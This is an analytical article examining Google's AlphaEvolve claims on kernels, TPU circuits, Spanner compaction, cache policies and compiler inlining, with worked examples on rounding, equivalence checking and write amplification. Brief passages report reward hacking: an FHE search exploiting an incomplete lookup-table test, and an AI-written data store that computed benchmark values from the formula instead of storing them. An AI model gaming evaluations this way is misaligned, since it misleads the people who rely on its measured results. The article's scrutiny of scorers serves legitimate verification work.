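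Computers, however, do this arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. They usually round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

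The same thing can happen when a kernel splits a sum into blocks. Suppose the computer keeps three significant digits and one entry of C is the sum of the products 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact total is 1,012, which rounds to 1,010 at three digits.

- With N = 4, a single block contains the whole sum. The computer adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. The same happens twice more, and the result is 1,000.
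- With N = 2, the first block gives 1,000 + 4, which again rounds to 1,000. The second gives 4 + 4 = 8. The total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The smaller block gives the better answer here, but not always. With the products −500, −500, 1,000 and 4, the larger block gives the exact total of 4 and the smaller one gives 0.

N matters because it divides the sum itself. TPU kernels generally work through the sum in pieces of length N and add each piece to a running total, as JAX's guide to writing them describes. NVIDIA describes the same procedure for GPUs. M and P only determine which entries of C the chip computes together, so changing them normally doesn't change how each entry is summed. But if a GPU has too few blocks to keep its cores busy, its software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts at the end. A different block size may also require a different hardware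 instruction, with its own order of addition.

Gemini's heuristic chooses all three sizes, including N, so the new heuristic could slightly change the kernel's output even though the mathematical operation is the same. "Correct by construction" here means only that no term can go missing.

The differences are usually tiny. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. AI training mostly uses less precise formats, which have much larger rounding errors, but kernels can limit these errors by keeping the running total in a more precise format than the inputs. In JAX's tutorial for NVIDIA GPUs, for instance, the comparison uses 16-bit inputs and 32-bit totals.

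Novikov and colleagues don't say which format the Gemini kernel uses for its totals. If it rounded them to 16 bits after each block, a smaller N would mean more rounding and perhaps a less accurate result. The scorer they describe measured only runtime, so a faster but less accurate kernel would still have scored better. Google's engineers would probably have avoided such a design and may also have compared the outputs, but Novikov and colleagues mention no numerical check in the white paper.

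Small rounding differences can still have visible effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% when the researchers changed the number of GPUs, the type of GPU or the number of requests processed together. An early rounding difference could change one word of the model's reasoning, which then changed everything after it. But the study tested a trained model answering questions, not a model in training, and the variation in accuracy doesn't show that any order of addition is worse than another.

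For Gemini, the most likely consequence is a loss of exact reproducibility. A fixed kernel normally gives the same output for the same input. For example, Thinking Machines Lab repeated one multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time. But if engineers repeat an old training run with the new heuristic, the numbers may slowly drift from the original. This is probably harmless, since changing the chip or compiler can have the same effect, but Google has not published a comparison of models trained with the old and new heuristics.

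Keeping the order fixed would reduce speed. Thinking Machines Lab wrote a GPU kernel whose result for one request does not depend on how many others it processes at the same time. It ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, partly because it could not adapt its block size to the input. AlphaEvolve found a gain of roughly the same size for Gemini by choosing block sizes better, although the two figures come from different chips and different comparisons.

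### Edits to compiler-generated attention code

AlphaEvolve had much more freedom in its work on FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for attention. Attention is the step in which a transformer weighs how much each part of a text matters to every other part. Google's version consists of a kernel and code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The XLA compiler translates both through several intermediate stages, each closer to the instructions the chip executes.

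AlphaEvolve edited the code at these intermediate stages, which engineers rarely modify. Novikov and colleagues explain that this form of the code is meant for debugging, not for people to edit, and that the compiler had already optimized it heavily. The search covered one configuration of a transformer that answers requests on GPUs at large scale. The goal was to reduce the total runtime of the kernel and the surrounding code.

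The kernel became 32% faster, and the surrounding code 15% faster. The announcement says "up to" 32.5% for the kernel, presumably the same result before rounding. Novikov and colleagues report only these two speedups, although the search was for a shorter total runtime. The combined speedup must lie between 15% and 32%. For example, it would be about 23% if the kernel had taken half the original time. The gains are for one configuration, and there is no held-out test on others.

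Nothing in the way these candidates are built guarantees that they are correct. A candidate could run faster by deleting a step that matters only for certain inputs, or by reading a value before another instruction has finished writing it. The scorer therefore tested correctness as well as speed, running each candidate on random inputs and comparing the outputs with those of the original code.

Random tests catch common mistakes quickly but can miss rare ones. If an edit gave a wrong answer for one input in a million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Novikov and colleagues don't say how many inputs they used or how close the outputs had to be. Some tolerance was probably necessary, because a harmless change in the order of addition would otherwise have counted as an error.

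After the search, human experts "rigorously confirmed" that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Random tests can't establish this because nobody could try every input, so the experts must have reasoned about the edits, for example by showing that two instructions don't depend on each other and can safely be swapped. Such reasoning is feasible for a modest number of edits to code with a fixed configuration. But Google has published neither the edits nor the argument, so outsiders can't check the result.

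Google does not claim to use the faster attention code in production. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration that could lead to better compilers. In the announcement, they write that such optimizations help experts find bottlenecks and enable "future savings in compute and energy". They open the announcement's infrastructure section with a general statement that Google has deployed AlphaEvolve's algorithms in its data centers, hardware and software, but they don't say this of FlashAttention specifically. Their one-year update, published in May 2026, has no new figures for this kernel or the one used to train Gemini.

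### A fuller account from encrypted computing

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how AlphaEvolve works on kernels. It describes a search by a team from Google, Google DeepMind and the Georgia Institute of Technology for faster ways to compute on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, so a cloud provider, for example, never sees its customers' information. But calculations need between a hundred and a hundred thousand times as much computing power and memory as they would on unencrypted data.

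The project covered two encryption schemes. TFHE encrypts single bits or small whole numbers, and its most important operation is bootstrapping, which refreshes an encrypted value so that the calculation can continue. CKKS encrypts lists of numbers, and the team tried to speed up rotating and multiplying these lists. The seed programs came from two TPU libraries, Jaxite and CROSS.

In this search, the scorer rejected any candidate that failed a correctness test, then timed the rest on real TPU v5e chips. It also reported how well each candidate used the chip's memory and arithmetic units, to guide the language models' next changes. The search used 100 chips and took less than 24 hours. The prompts directed it toward better scheduling and data layout, not new cryptographic algorithms.

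| Operation | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE bootstrapping | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5× |
| Blind rotation, the slowest part of bootstrapping | 9.4 ms | 3.5 ms | 2.7× |
| CKKS rotation | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31× |
| CKKS multiplication | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18× |

Gorantala and colleagues list a 2.85× speedup for blind rotation, but their times give 2.7×. Their text and table also differ by a few hundredths of a millisecond for CKKS rotation. These small errors don't affect the conclusion. Readers can notice them only because the study reports before-and-after times, which the white paper doesn't do for Gemini or FlashAttention.

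The TFHE gain came mainly from three changes. The first was to process eight rounds of a loop together, so that the program loaded their shared data only once. This cut the time from 10 to 7.8 ms. The second split a large array in two so that the chip could load one part while computing with the other, which cut the time to 6.3 ms. The third removed a conversion between number formats and gave the largest reduction, to about 3.5 ms.

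The last change is safe only because the numbers involved lie between 0 and 255. The program now uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that represents every whole number up to 256 exactly but rounds 257 to 256. If someone later reused the code with larger numbers, it could produce wrong results without any warning. A reviewer therefore has to know where the numbers come from, as well as whether the tests passed.

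For TFHE, the scorer encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. For CKKS, it used a hidden set of fixed encrypted inputs with known encrypted outputs. A fixed set covers fewer cases than fresh random inputs, but hiding it makes it harder for a candidate to fit the answers. When a search could also change the encryption settings, the team required at least 128-bit security, a common standard, and ran long calculations to check that the results could still be decrypted correctly.

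Even so, an early version did not test every value of a small lookup table when the team tried to improve an AND gate, a basic logical operation. With three binary inputs, such a table has only eight entries. The team changed the scorer to check every entry, and Gorantala and colleagues conclude that thorough tests are essential to prevent reward hacking.

Speeding up one part of a program doesn't always speed up the whole. Bootstrapping got no faster when AlphaEvolve worked only on polynomial multiplication. Its time fell from 10 to 5.6 ms when the scorer timed the entire operation and AlphaEvolve could change more of it. This is a reason to care about the 1% figure for Gemini, because the 23% figure covers only the kernel.

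The speedups depend partly on how good the seed programs were. Several members of the team had helped to write Jaxite and CROSS, so they were experts improving their own work. But the large gain for TFHE suggests that Jaxite had more room for improvement than CROSS. The team timed everything on one type of TPU. Some of the gains came from array sizes that XLA happened to handle well, and these gains might not carry over to another chip or a later version of the compiler.

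A programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like software to check that the new code is equivalent to the old, but they call this an unsolved research problem. They link to three publicly proposed changes to Jaxite, one for each of the main TFHE improvements, so outsiders can read the code and could repeat the measurements on a rented TPU. They do not say that any Google service uses this code.

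### Oak Ridge's work on Frontier

Outside Google, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, have used AlphaEvolve on kernels. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius describe how it was connected to Frontier, the laboratory's supercomputer, and how the candidates ran directly on Frontier's AMD GPUs. The kernels used mixed precision, meaning they did some of the arithmetic in less precise formats to save time. Lower precision can affect far more than the last digit of a result, so the scorer checked each candidate against rules for numerical accuracy.

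Neither Google nor the laboratory has given a speedup for these kernels. In MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, said that work that could take months or even years had taken something like days. He also said that the results depended on how the team defined its goals, and that the team had designed the scoring to emphasize correctness. The code still needs rigorous testing and expert review before it can become part of a scientific application. Hernandez said that people are "starting to become the bottleneck in verifying" AI output in general.

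## The arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU

Google could have restored the old scheduling rule or kernel if the new one had caused trouble. It can't replace a circuit in a finished chip, so engineers have to find any mistake in the circuit before manufacturing begins.

### From Verilog to silicon

Engineers usually describe a chip first at the register-transfer level (RTL). A chip keeps values in registers, small stores that update at each tick of a clock. The RTL description, which looks much like a program, covers those values and the calculations the chip does between ticks. In Verilog, a common language for RTL, `a + b` describes an adder without specifying its gates.

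Synthesis tools translate the RTL into a network of simple parts, such as AND and OR gates, and simplify the network, for instance by deleting gates whose output never changes. Other software then places the gates on the chip and routes the wires between them. The engineers check that every signal arrives before the next clock tick and send the layout to the factory. The factory prints the circuit onto silicon layer by layer, using a set of masks that work like stencils.

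A mistake in the RTL is easy to fix if engineers find it early, because they can edit a line and run the tools again. After manufacture, the same correction can require new masks, which cost millions of dollars for an advanced chip, and months of waiting for new chips. The chips already in use keep the fault. Software can sometimes avoid the faulty operation, but it usually runs more slowly as a result.

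The best-known case of a faulty chip also involved arithmetic. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions because a table in its division circuit lacked five entries. Intel estimated that the fault affected about one random division in nine billion. Intel still eventually offered to replace the chips, and set aside $475 million to cover the costs.

Google's usual precautions against faulty TPUs would not help with such an error. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a hardware news site's report on a Google talk, the newest training chip can test itself during idle cycles, and the system around it can replace a bad chip with a spare. This works when a chip breaks, but a design error is present in every chip, including the spares. A design error can also carry over to later products. Kumari,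 in *Google expands 8th Gen Tensor series with agents workload-focused AI chips*, reports that Google's TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the earlier TPU 8t, and that the TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips in one package.

### The 2025 rewrite

AlphaEvolve worked on the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit, the part of a TPU that does most of the calculation for a neural network. Novikov and colleagues write in the white paper that this code was already highly optimized. The search was meant to reduce the circuit's area and power use while preserving its core functionality, which would leave more room on the chip for other circuits and less heat to remove.

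AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Google has published neither the old code nor the new. Novikov and colleagues don't say how many bits the rewrite removed, which number format the circuit handles, or how the scorer estimated area and power.

An invented circuit can show how unnecessary bits arise. It multiplies four pairs of unsigned 4-bit numbers and adds up the products. The largest 4-bit number is 15, so each product is at most 225 and the sum is at most 900. Ten bits can hold any whole number up to 1,023. Suppose, however, that an engineer has reused a 12-bit adder from an older design. The two highest bits of its result are always zero, and a small edit removes them:

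```
wire [11:0] sum;   // before: 12 bits
wire [9:0]  sum;   // after: 10 bits
```

Removing a third bit would cause errors, since nine bits can hold numbers only up to 511. If all eight inputs were 15, the circuit would return 388 instead of 900, because the missing bit is worth 512.

The right width is harder to determine in a real chip. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) describes Google's first TPU, whose matrix unit produced 16-bit products and collected their sums in 32-bit accumulators. Each sum that left the unit combined 256 products. If the inputs were unsigned 8-bit numbers, a sum could reach 16,646,400, which takes 24 bits. The other eight bits allowed 258 of these sums to be added without overflow. If Google's programs never added more than 16 of them, four bits in each accumulator would have been unnecessary. But engineers could not have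 learned how many sums the programs added from the circuit alone, and without those four bits a later program that added more could have produced wrong answers.

### How equivalence checking works

Engineers can test a rewrite by simulation, in which software gives both versions of the circuit the same inputs and compares the results. For the invented circuit, they could try every input. Its eight 4-bit numbers have about 4.3 billion combinations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would finish in under five seconds. A circuit with two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take the same computer about 585 years, so simulation can cover only a tiny sample of them.

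Equivalence checking is a proof by software that two circuits give the same output for every input. It doesn't need to try the inputs one by one:

1. The tool joins the circuits by connecting both to the same inputs.
2. It compares each output bit of one circuit with the matching bit of the other, using a gate that returns 1 if they differ. If the new circuit has fewer output bits, the tool fills the gap with zeros. It then combines all the comparisons into one signal, D, which is 1 whenever the two results differ anywhere.
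3. It translates every gate into a logical condition. For an AND gate, for example, the condition is that the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1.
4. It asks a program called a solver for any input that meets all these conditions and makes D equal to 1.

If the solver finds such an input, the engineers have a case in which the rewrite fails. For the 9-bit version of the invented circuit, the solver might return eight 15s. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

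The solver saves time by ruling out many inputs at once. It assumes a value for one signal, works out what this implies for the gates nearby, and continues until it finds an answer or a contradiction. If it finds a contradiction, it records the combination of values that caused it and never tries that combination again. In the invented circuit, the top bit of the 12-bit sum could be 1 only if the sum reached 2,048. Once the solver has shown that the adder can't produce such a sum, it doesn't have to check the individual products that might have added up to it.

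Some circuits are still too complicated for the tool to check, and multipliers are notoriously difficult. A small rewrite is easier to check than a new design because the old and new circuits are mostly identical, and the tool can prove that the matching parts agree before checking the rest. *ArithsGen* (2022) presents a program that generates arithmetic circuits. Its developers used both methods, simulating the smaller circuits and checking the larger ones with the verification functions of ABC, an open-source tool for logic circuits.

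A basic equivalence check pairs the registers of the old circuit with those of the new one and compares the calculations between registers. If a rewrite removes bits from a register, those bits in the old circuit have no counterpart in the new one. The engineers then have to prove that the removed bits were not needed, for instance by showing that they start at zero and that no clock tick can change them.

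Even a complete proof covers only the circuit's logic, not whether signals arrive in time. Engineers check timing separately, once they know the gates and the length of the wires. A narrower adder is often faster, but rearranging the gates can make the circuit slower.

The proof also gives no information about power. The power that a wire uses when it switches is roughly proportional to

α × C × V² × f

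where α is how often the wire switches per clock tick, C is its capacitance (the charge it takes for each volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Three of these depend on the design and its settings, but α depends on the data. In the invented circuit, the two unnecessary bits never switch, so α is zero and their removal saves only the small current that leaks through idle gates and the power needed to clock any registers. If the unnecessary bits in Google's circuit did change, and later steps simply ignored them, removing them could have saved more. Estimating the saving would require data from real workloads.

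The proof compares the new circuit with the old one, not with what the engineers intended. If the old circuit mishandled negative numbers, an equivalent new one would too. Engineers therefore also need to test the old circuit against an independent description of the arithmetic.

### What Google checked

In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues write that a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works correctly. According to the white paper, TPU designers also validated the change, so people who knew the circuit took part, as they did for the attention kernel. Neither account names the methods. Equivalence checking is common in chip design and well suited to a small rewrite, so Google's engineers probably used it, perhaps with simulation. They must also have run the usual timing checks on the whole chip. Google has published no results from any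 of these checks.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the rewrite was correct. Novikov and colleagues state in the white paper that synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, "also independently caught" the improvement. These tools normally change a circuit only when its logic guarantees the same results. If they removed the same bits, those bits were unnecessary for every input the circuit could receive, not only for those that today's programs use.

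### What the synthesis tools had already found

The same statement makes a large gain unlikely. If the synthesis tools would have removed the bits anyway, the finished chip would have had almost the same area and power consumption without AlphaEvolve. "Caught" could also mean that the tools only warned the engineers about the bits, in which case the engineers could have removed them by hand. The announcement mentions the unnecessary bits and the upcoming TPU but not the synthesis tools, so someone who read only the announcement would probably expect a smaller or more efficient chip.

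Synthesis tools don't find every unnecessary bit, as the invented circuit shows. A simple rule is that the sum of two numbers needs at most one bit more than the wider of the two. Suppose the circuit adds the four products one after another:

| Step | Largest possible value | Bits needed | Bits according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | 225 | 8 | 8 |
| Add the second | 450 | 9 | 9 |
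| Add the third | 675 | 10 | 10 |
| Add the fourth | 900 | 10 | 11 |

A tool that relied on this rule would remove only one of the two unnecessary bits from the 12-bit adder. To remove the other, it would need to calculate that the total can't exceed 900. But if the circuit added the products in pairs and then added the two results, the rule would give 8 bits for each product, 9 for each pair's sum and 10 for the total, and the tool would remove both. The way engineers write the RTL can therefore affect how many unnecessary bits the tools remove.

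In *ArithsGen*'s measurements, adders written as one flat network consumed 25–31% less power than the same kinds of adder divided into nested blocks, because the synthesis tool could optimize the flat version better. However, the tool had a built-in option to flatten the blocks.

Google's statement also leaves unclear how the scorer estimated area. If the scorer had run the same synthesis tools on every candidate before measuring area, the old and new versions would have scored nearly the same, and the search would have had little reason to prefer the rewrite. The scorer may have used a faster, rougher estimate that still counted the unnecessary bits. Much of the measured gain would then have disappeared later in the design process, although the rewrite was sound.

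A small project outside Google ran into similar limits. *MAC units for a 2x2 int8 systolic array on Tiny Tapeout* (2026) describes an attempt to shrink a chip with four units that multiply 8-bit numbers and add up the results. The attempt saved little area because the original multiplier was already good and the synthesis tools came close to the best possible circuit for numbers of this size. In two of the four units, one of the numbers to be added was always zero, and the tools had already removed most of the logic for that addition.

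Arithmetic took up about 45% of that chip, so a 10% saving in the arithmetic would have reduced the total area by only 4.5%. The share is larger in chips with more units. The first TPU had 65,536 units, and a real saving of a few gates in each would be worthwhile in a chip like that. In Google's case, it is uncertain whether AlphaEvolve removed any gates that the synthesis tools would have left in place.

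The rewrite may have had other benefits, since cleaner RTL is easier to read, runs slightly faster in simulation and gives engineers a better early estimate of the chip's size. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues call the work an "early exploration" and present the rewrite as evidence that AlphaEvolve can improve RTL early in the design process. They add that engineers can read its suggestions directly in Verilog.

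### The "counterintuitive" circuit of 2026

Google made bolder claims in its one-year update of May 2026, in which Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for optimizing the next generation of TPUs. They quote Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, who says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it became part of the silicon of Google's next-generation TPUs. The update does not identify the chip or the circuit, give figures for area or power, or describe the checks.

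Dean seems more likely to be referring to a different circuit from the 2025 one, though his brief remark is the only public evidence that it exists. He calls the change counterintuitive, but Novikov and colleagues had described the 2025 change as simple, and ordinary synthesis tools had found it too. He also calls his case the "latest example" of TPUs helping to design their successors. He could still mean the 2025 circuit, since both accounts describe one circuit in a future TPU, and a change accepted by May 2025 could have reached silicon a year later.

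The next-generation chips are probably the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for running trained models. Google had announced both two weeks before the update, and neither was generally available yet. Dean may instead have meant their successors.

Two Google pages on the eighth-generation TPU, Gupta and Mugazambi's *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (2026) and Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, don't mention AlphaEvolve. Gupta and Mugazambi describe the chips' memory, networks and number formats in detail, but don't give the area or power of any arithmetic circuit. Both pages report up to twice the performance per watt of the previous generation, Ironwood, but this figure covers too many changes to isolate the effect of one circuit. For example, the TPU 8t can now calculate directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers, which Gupta and Mugazambi say doubles the throughput of its matrix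 unit.

Google made a more specific claim at Hot Chips 2026, a conference for chip designers. ServeTheHome reports that one slide was titled "TPUs Build TPUs", and that AI models had reduced the power consumption of the TPU 8t and saved area in parts of both chips, which made room for more computing cores. If the savings came from the arithmetic circuits, they would go well beyond the 2025 result. But the report has no numbers and doesn't name the AI models.

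The savings reported at Hot Chips could have come from AlphaEvolve, from AlphaChip, from both or from another tool that Google hasn't named. AlphaChip is Google's AI system for deciding where to place the components of a chip. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes extensions of that work to other stages of chip design, including logic synthesis, which can also affect area and power.

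## Storage, cache and compiler heuristics

In Google's one-year update of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues also report results for the Spanner database, caches and compilers. They cover all three in four sentences, without naming a scorer, a baseline or a release date. The cache and compiler results probably come from papers by Google researchers that describe the experiments in detail. Google doesn't appear to have published a paper on the Spanner change.

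### How Spanner's storage works

Spanner stores data in a log-structured merge tree, which suits databases with many writes. When a customer changes a record, the database keeps the new version in memory until the space set aside for new data is full. It then sorts everything there and writes it to disk as a new file, leaving the old version in place.

The versions of a record are soon spread across many files, so finding the latest one takes longer. The database therefore runs compactions, which merge several sorted files into new ones and drop outdated versions. *Constructing and Analyzing the LSM Compaction Design Space*, by Sarkar, Staratzis and colleagues, describes the result as a series of levels with exponentially increasing capacity. New data enters at the top, and compactions gradually move it down.

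Each compaction writes data to disk again, although the customer hasn't changed it. Write amplification measures this extra work:

write amplification = data written to storage / data the customer asked to write

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve refined Spanner's compaction heuristics and cut write amplification by 20%. If a customer writes 1 GB and the database eventually writes 10 GB to disk, the write amplification is 10, and a 20% cut would reduce the 10 GB to 8 GB. Drives then have more time for other requests, and flash drives last longer because writing wears them out. But the database doesn't necessarily take up less disk space, since most of the 10 GB were repeated copies that later compactions replaced.

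### The cost of writing less

A database can reduce its writes by merging less, but then it has to check more files when it looks something up. *Time To Replace Your Filter* (2025) gives formulas for two common strategies. In both, each level can hold g times as much as the one above.

- Leveled compaction allows no overlap between the files in a level, so a lookup checks only one file per level. The database has to merge arriving data into the existing files, and may rewrite a record up to g times per level.
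- Size-tiered compaction lets up to g overlapping files collect in a level and then merges them all at once. It writes each record only once per level, but a lookup may have to check g files per level.

Suppose the largest level holds 1,000 times as much as the memory set aside for new data:

| Strategy | g | Levels | Writes per record, at most | Files per lookup, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leveled | 10 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
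| Leveled | 5.6 | 4 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Size-tiered | 10 | 3 | 3 | 30 |

Changing g from 10 to 5.6 reduces the maximum number of writes by 25%, more than the cut Google reports, and requires no new idea. However, each lookup has to check one more file. Databases often keep small summaries of their files in memory, which let them skip most files that don't contain the record, so the extra work may be smaller.

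Compaction also affects disk space. Outdated versions take up room until a compaction removes them, so a database that waits longer to compact needs larger disks. Merging also needs temporary space. Dayan, Weiss and colleagues point out that a database that merges whole levels at once needs at least twice as much storage while it compacts the largest level.

A better heuristic can sometimes reduce writes without either drawback, for example by improving the choice of which file the database moves down next. *Multi-Queue SSD I/O Modeling & Its Implications for Data Structure Design* (2025) describes how RocksDB, a widely used storage engine, picks the file that overlaps with the fewest files in the next level. The database has to rewrite three files if the one it picks overlaps with two others, and nine if it overlaps with eight.

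The 20% improvement could have almost no downside if AlphaEvolve improved a choice of this kind. But if it found a rule that compacts less often, Spanner may now read more slowly or need more disk space. Google reports neither read speed nor disk use, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

The scorer presumably measured write amplification, but something else must have constrained the search, because a rule that never compacted would have had the lowest write amplification. Either the scorer also counted reads or disk space, or code outside the evolved heuristic limited how long Spanner could put off a compaction. The choice of test data matters too. Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026) recounts an example from a conference talk in which an AI-written data store ran six times faster because it had stopped storing the values, which it could calculate from the benchmark's formula.

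Google's update says that AlphaEvolve improved Spanner's efficiency, but not how many of its databases use the new heuristic.

### Which cache Google means

A cache is a small, fast store for copies of data that also exist somewhere slower. When it is full and new data arrives, a replacement policy decides what to discard. The best-known policy, least recently used (LRU), discards the data that has gone unused the longest.

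LRU usually works well but can fail badly. Suppose a cache has room for three items and a program reads A, B, C and D over and over. When the program first needs D, LRU discards A, which the program needs next. It then discards B to make room for A, and so on, so the program never finds what it needs in the cache. If the policy always kept A and B instead, half of the program's reads would find their data there.

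Google's update says that AlphaEvolve helped find better cache policies in two days, where people had previously needed months. It doesn't specify which kind of cache, and processors, databases and web servers all have them. The likely source is *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project by researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley. Both accounts mention two days and a "concerted, human-intensive effort spanning months", and the update thanks Gupta and Jain. If this is the source, the cache is a processor's last-level cache, the last one the processor checks before main memory.

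### The two-day cache policy

The scorer was ChampSim, a widely used processor simulator. It runs recorded sequences of instructions, called traces, and calculates how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. For the two-day search, Gupta and colleagues used 11 public traces of Google workloads and a simulated four-core processor. The score was the average speedup over LRU, with and without prefetching (loading data before the program requests it).

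AlphaEvolve started from Mockingjay, a 2022 policy that performs well on standard benchmarks, and discarded most of it. The result, Policy62, resembles an older policy called SHiP, which keeps a count for each instruction to predict whether the data that instruction loads will be useful again. Policy62 learns faster than SHiP because it updates the count at every access instead of when data leaves the cache.

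| Policy | Speedup over LRU without prefetching | Speedup over LRU with prefetching |
|---|---|---|
| SHiP | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Policy61, from a four-day search | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Policy62, from a two-day search | 6.1% | 8.2% |

Policy62's headline gain over SHiP is 5.3% with prefetching and about 3% without it. Mockingjay, with prefetching, was 9.5% slower than LRU on these traces, which suggests that earlier designers did not have such workloads in mind. AlphaEvolve needed 18 days to gain 0.9% over Mockingjay on SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that those designers had studied for years. The two-day result therefore came from a problem with more room for improvement.

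The comparison with months of human work is an estimate. Gupta and colleagues write that designing such a policy by hand "would require" months; in the update, this became "previously required". For SPEC 2006, however, they asked the creators of earlier policies how long development had taken, and concluded that AlphaEvolve was three to five times faster. As with the Gemini kernel, the reported time covers only the search, and here it also excludes the team's manual check that the policies were suitable for real hardware.

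Each candidate ran for 20 million instructions during the search, and the final test ran Policy62 for 75 million on the same 11 traces. The longer run tests whether the gain lasts on the same programs, but not whether it carries over to others. A real processor would finish 75 million instructions in well under a tenth of a second. Gupta and colleagues kept the runs short because ChampSim is slow, and they admit that some gains in short runs did not hold up in longer ones.

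Neither account states that any processor uses Policy62. Google would have to build it into a chip first, and ChampSim doesn't estimate how much area the extra circuits would need or whether they would slow the clock.

ChampSim is public, and other projects have used similar methods. In *CACHEFORGE* (2026), a language model rewrites cache policies and ChampSim scores them. In *Agentic Architect* (2026), the search started from LRU and produced a policy that ranks data by how much time the processor would lose fetching it again. Policy62 instead predicts whether the program will reuse the data.

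### Function inlining

Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve "provided insights" for new compiler strategies, which cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. The phrase could mean that AlphaEvolve wrote the strategies or that engineers designed them after studying its results. Two months later, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius credited AlphaEvolve directly with the reduction, without mentioning insights.

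*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant published work. Magellan uses AlphaEvolve to rewrite heuristics inside LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, and XLA. Its main test was function inlining. Programs consist of functions that call each other, and a compiler can replace a call with a copy of the function's code. Suppose each call takes three instructions:

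| Function | Number of calls | Size without inlining | Size with inlining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 instructions | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| 12 instructions | 5 | 27 | 60 |
| 2 instructions | 5 | 17 | 10 |

Inlining can therefore make a program smaller or larger. It can also allow further savings, for example when a copied function always receives the same number and the compiler can delete the code for every other case. No known fast method finds the best set of calls to inline in a large program, so compilers rely on heuristics.

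To score a candidate, Magellan built a version of LLVM with the new heuristic, used it to compile one of Google's internal search applications, and measured the size of the compiled program. The search started from a heuristic that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, a heuristic limited to 38 predefined facts about each call made the program 4.27% smaller than LLVM's standard heuristic did. A heuristic that could use any information LLVM has about the code made it 5.23% smaller.

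The evolved rule is short enough to read. It inlines any function with fewer than ten instructions, and most functions with up to 150 instructions that the program uses only once. For the rest, it adds up the instructions, counting each call or branch three times and each memory access twice, and compares the total with a limit that depends on the function and the call.

Chen and colleagues count 143 lines of code in the evolved heuristic, against 2,115 in LLVM's standard one. They caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the standard heuristic also has to make programs fast.

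The published code contains at least one programming mistake. The rule subtracts penalties from the limit and is supposed to stop at zero, but it stores the limit as an unsigned number, which can't be negative. If a subtraction went below zero, the limit would jump to about four billion and the rule would inline almost anything. This may never happen, because the only penalty that could cause it is for arguments of the wrong type, which LLVM normally doesn't allow.

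LLVM, like Borg, checks which choices are valid before it consults the heuristic, so even a bad choice should affect only the program's size and speed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the compiler's output is always correct, but this again assumes that the surrounding software has no hidden bug.

### Magellan and the 9% figure

Chen and colleagues tested the rule more broadly than Google tested most of the other results. They compiled versions of the search application from four consecutive months, and the rule saved between 5.75% and 5.95% each time. They then compiled more than ten other production programs, including some for embedded devices, and the rule saved 8.79% on average.

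This is probably the "nearly 9%" in the update. The number fits, the storage footprint of software is a natural way to describe program size, and the update thanks several of the researchers who worked on Magellan. But Google hasn't confirmed the connection, and Magellan isn't its only compiler work with AlphaEvolve. In *AI-PROPELLER*, Ananda, Gupta and Grossman (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve how a compiler arranges code in memory. They timed the candidates on real hardware and made large applications 0.23% to 1.6% faster. That project was about speed, so it is a less likely source for a figure about size.

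If the 9% does come from Magellan, much of the saving may not be new. Google already had a neural network that made the same inlining decisions. In an earlier talk also called *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) listed Chrome on mobile phones, the Fuchsia operating system and the Google Search app for Android among the network's users. The network saved 8.52% on average on the same production programs.

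Suppose a program takes up 100 MB with LLVM's standard heuristic, presumably the baseline for both averages. The neural network would reduce it to 91.48 MB and the evolved rule to 91.21 MB. Switching to the rule would therefore save about 0.3% for a team that used the network and nearly 9% for a team that used the standard heuristic. The network was about two years old, and the researchers had not retrained it for the comparison, so a newer one might have matched or beaten the rule.

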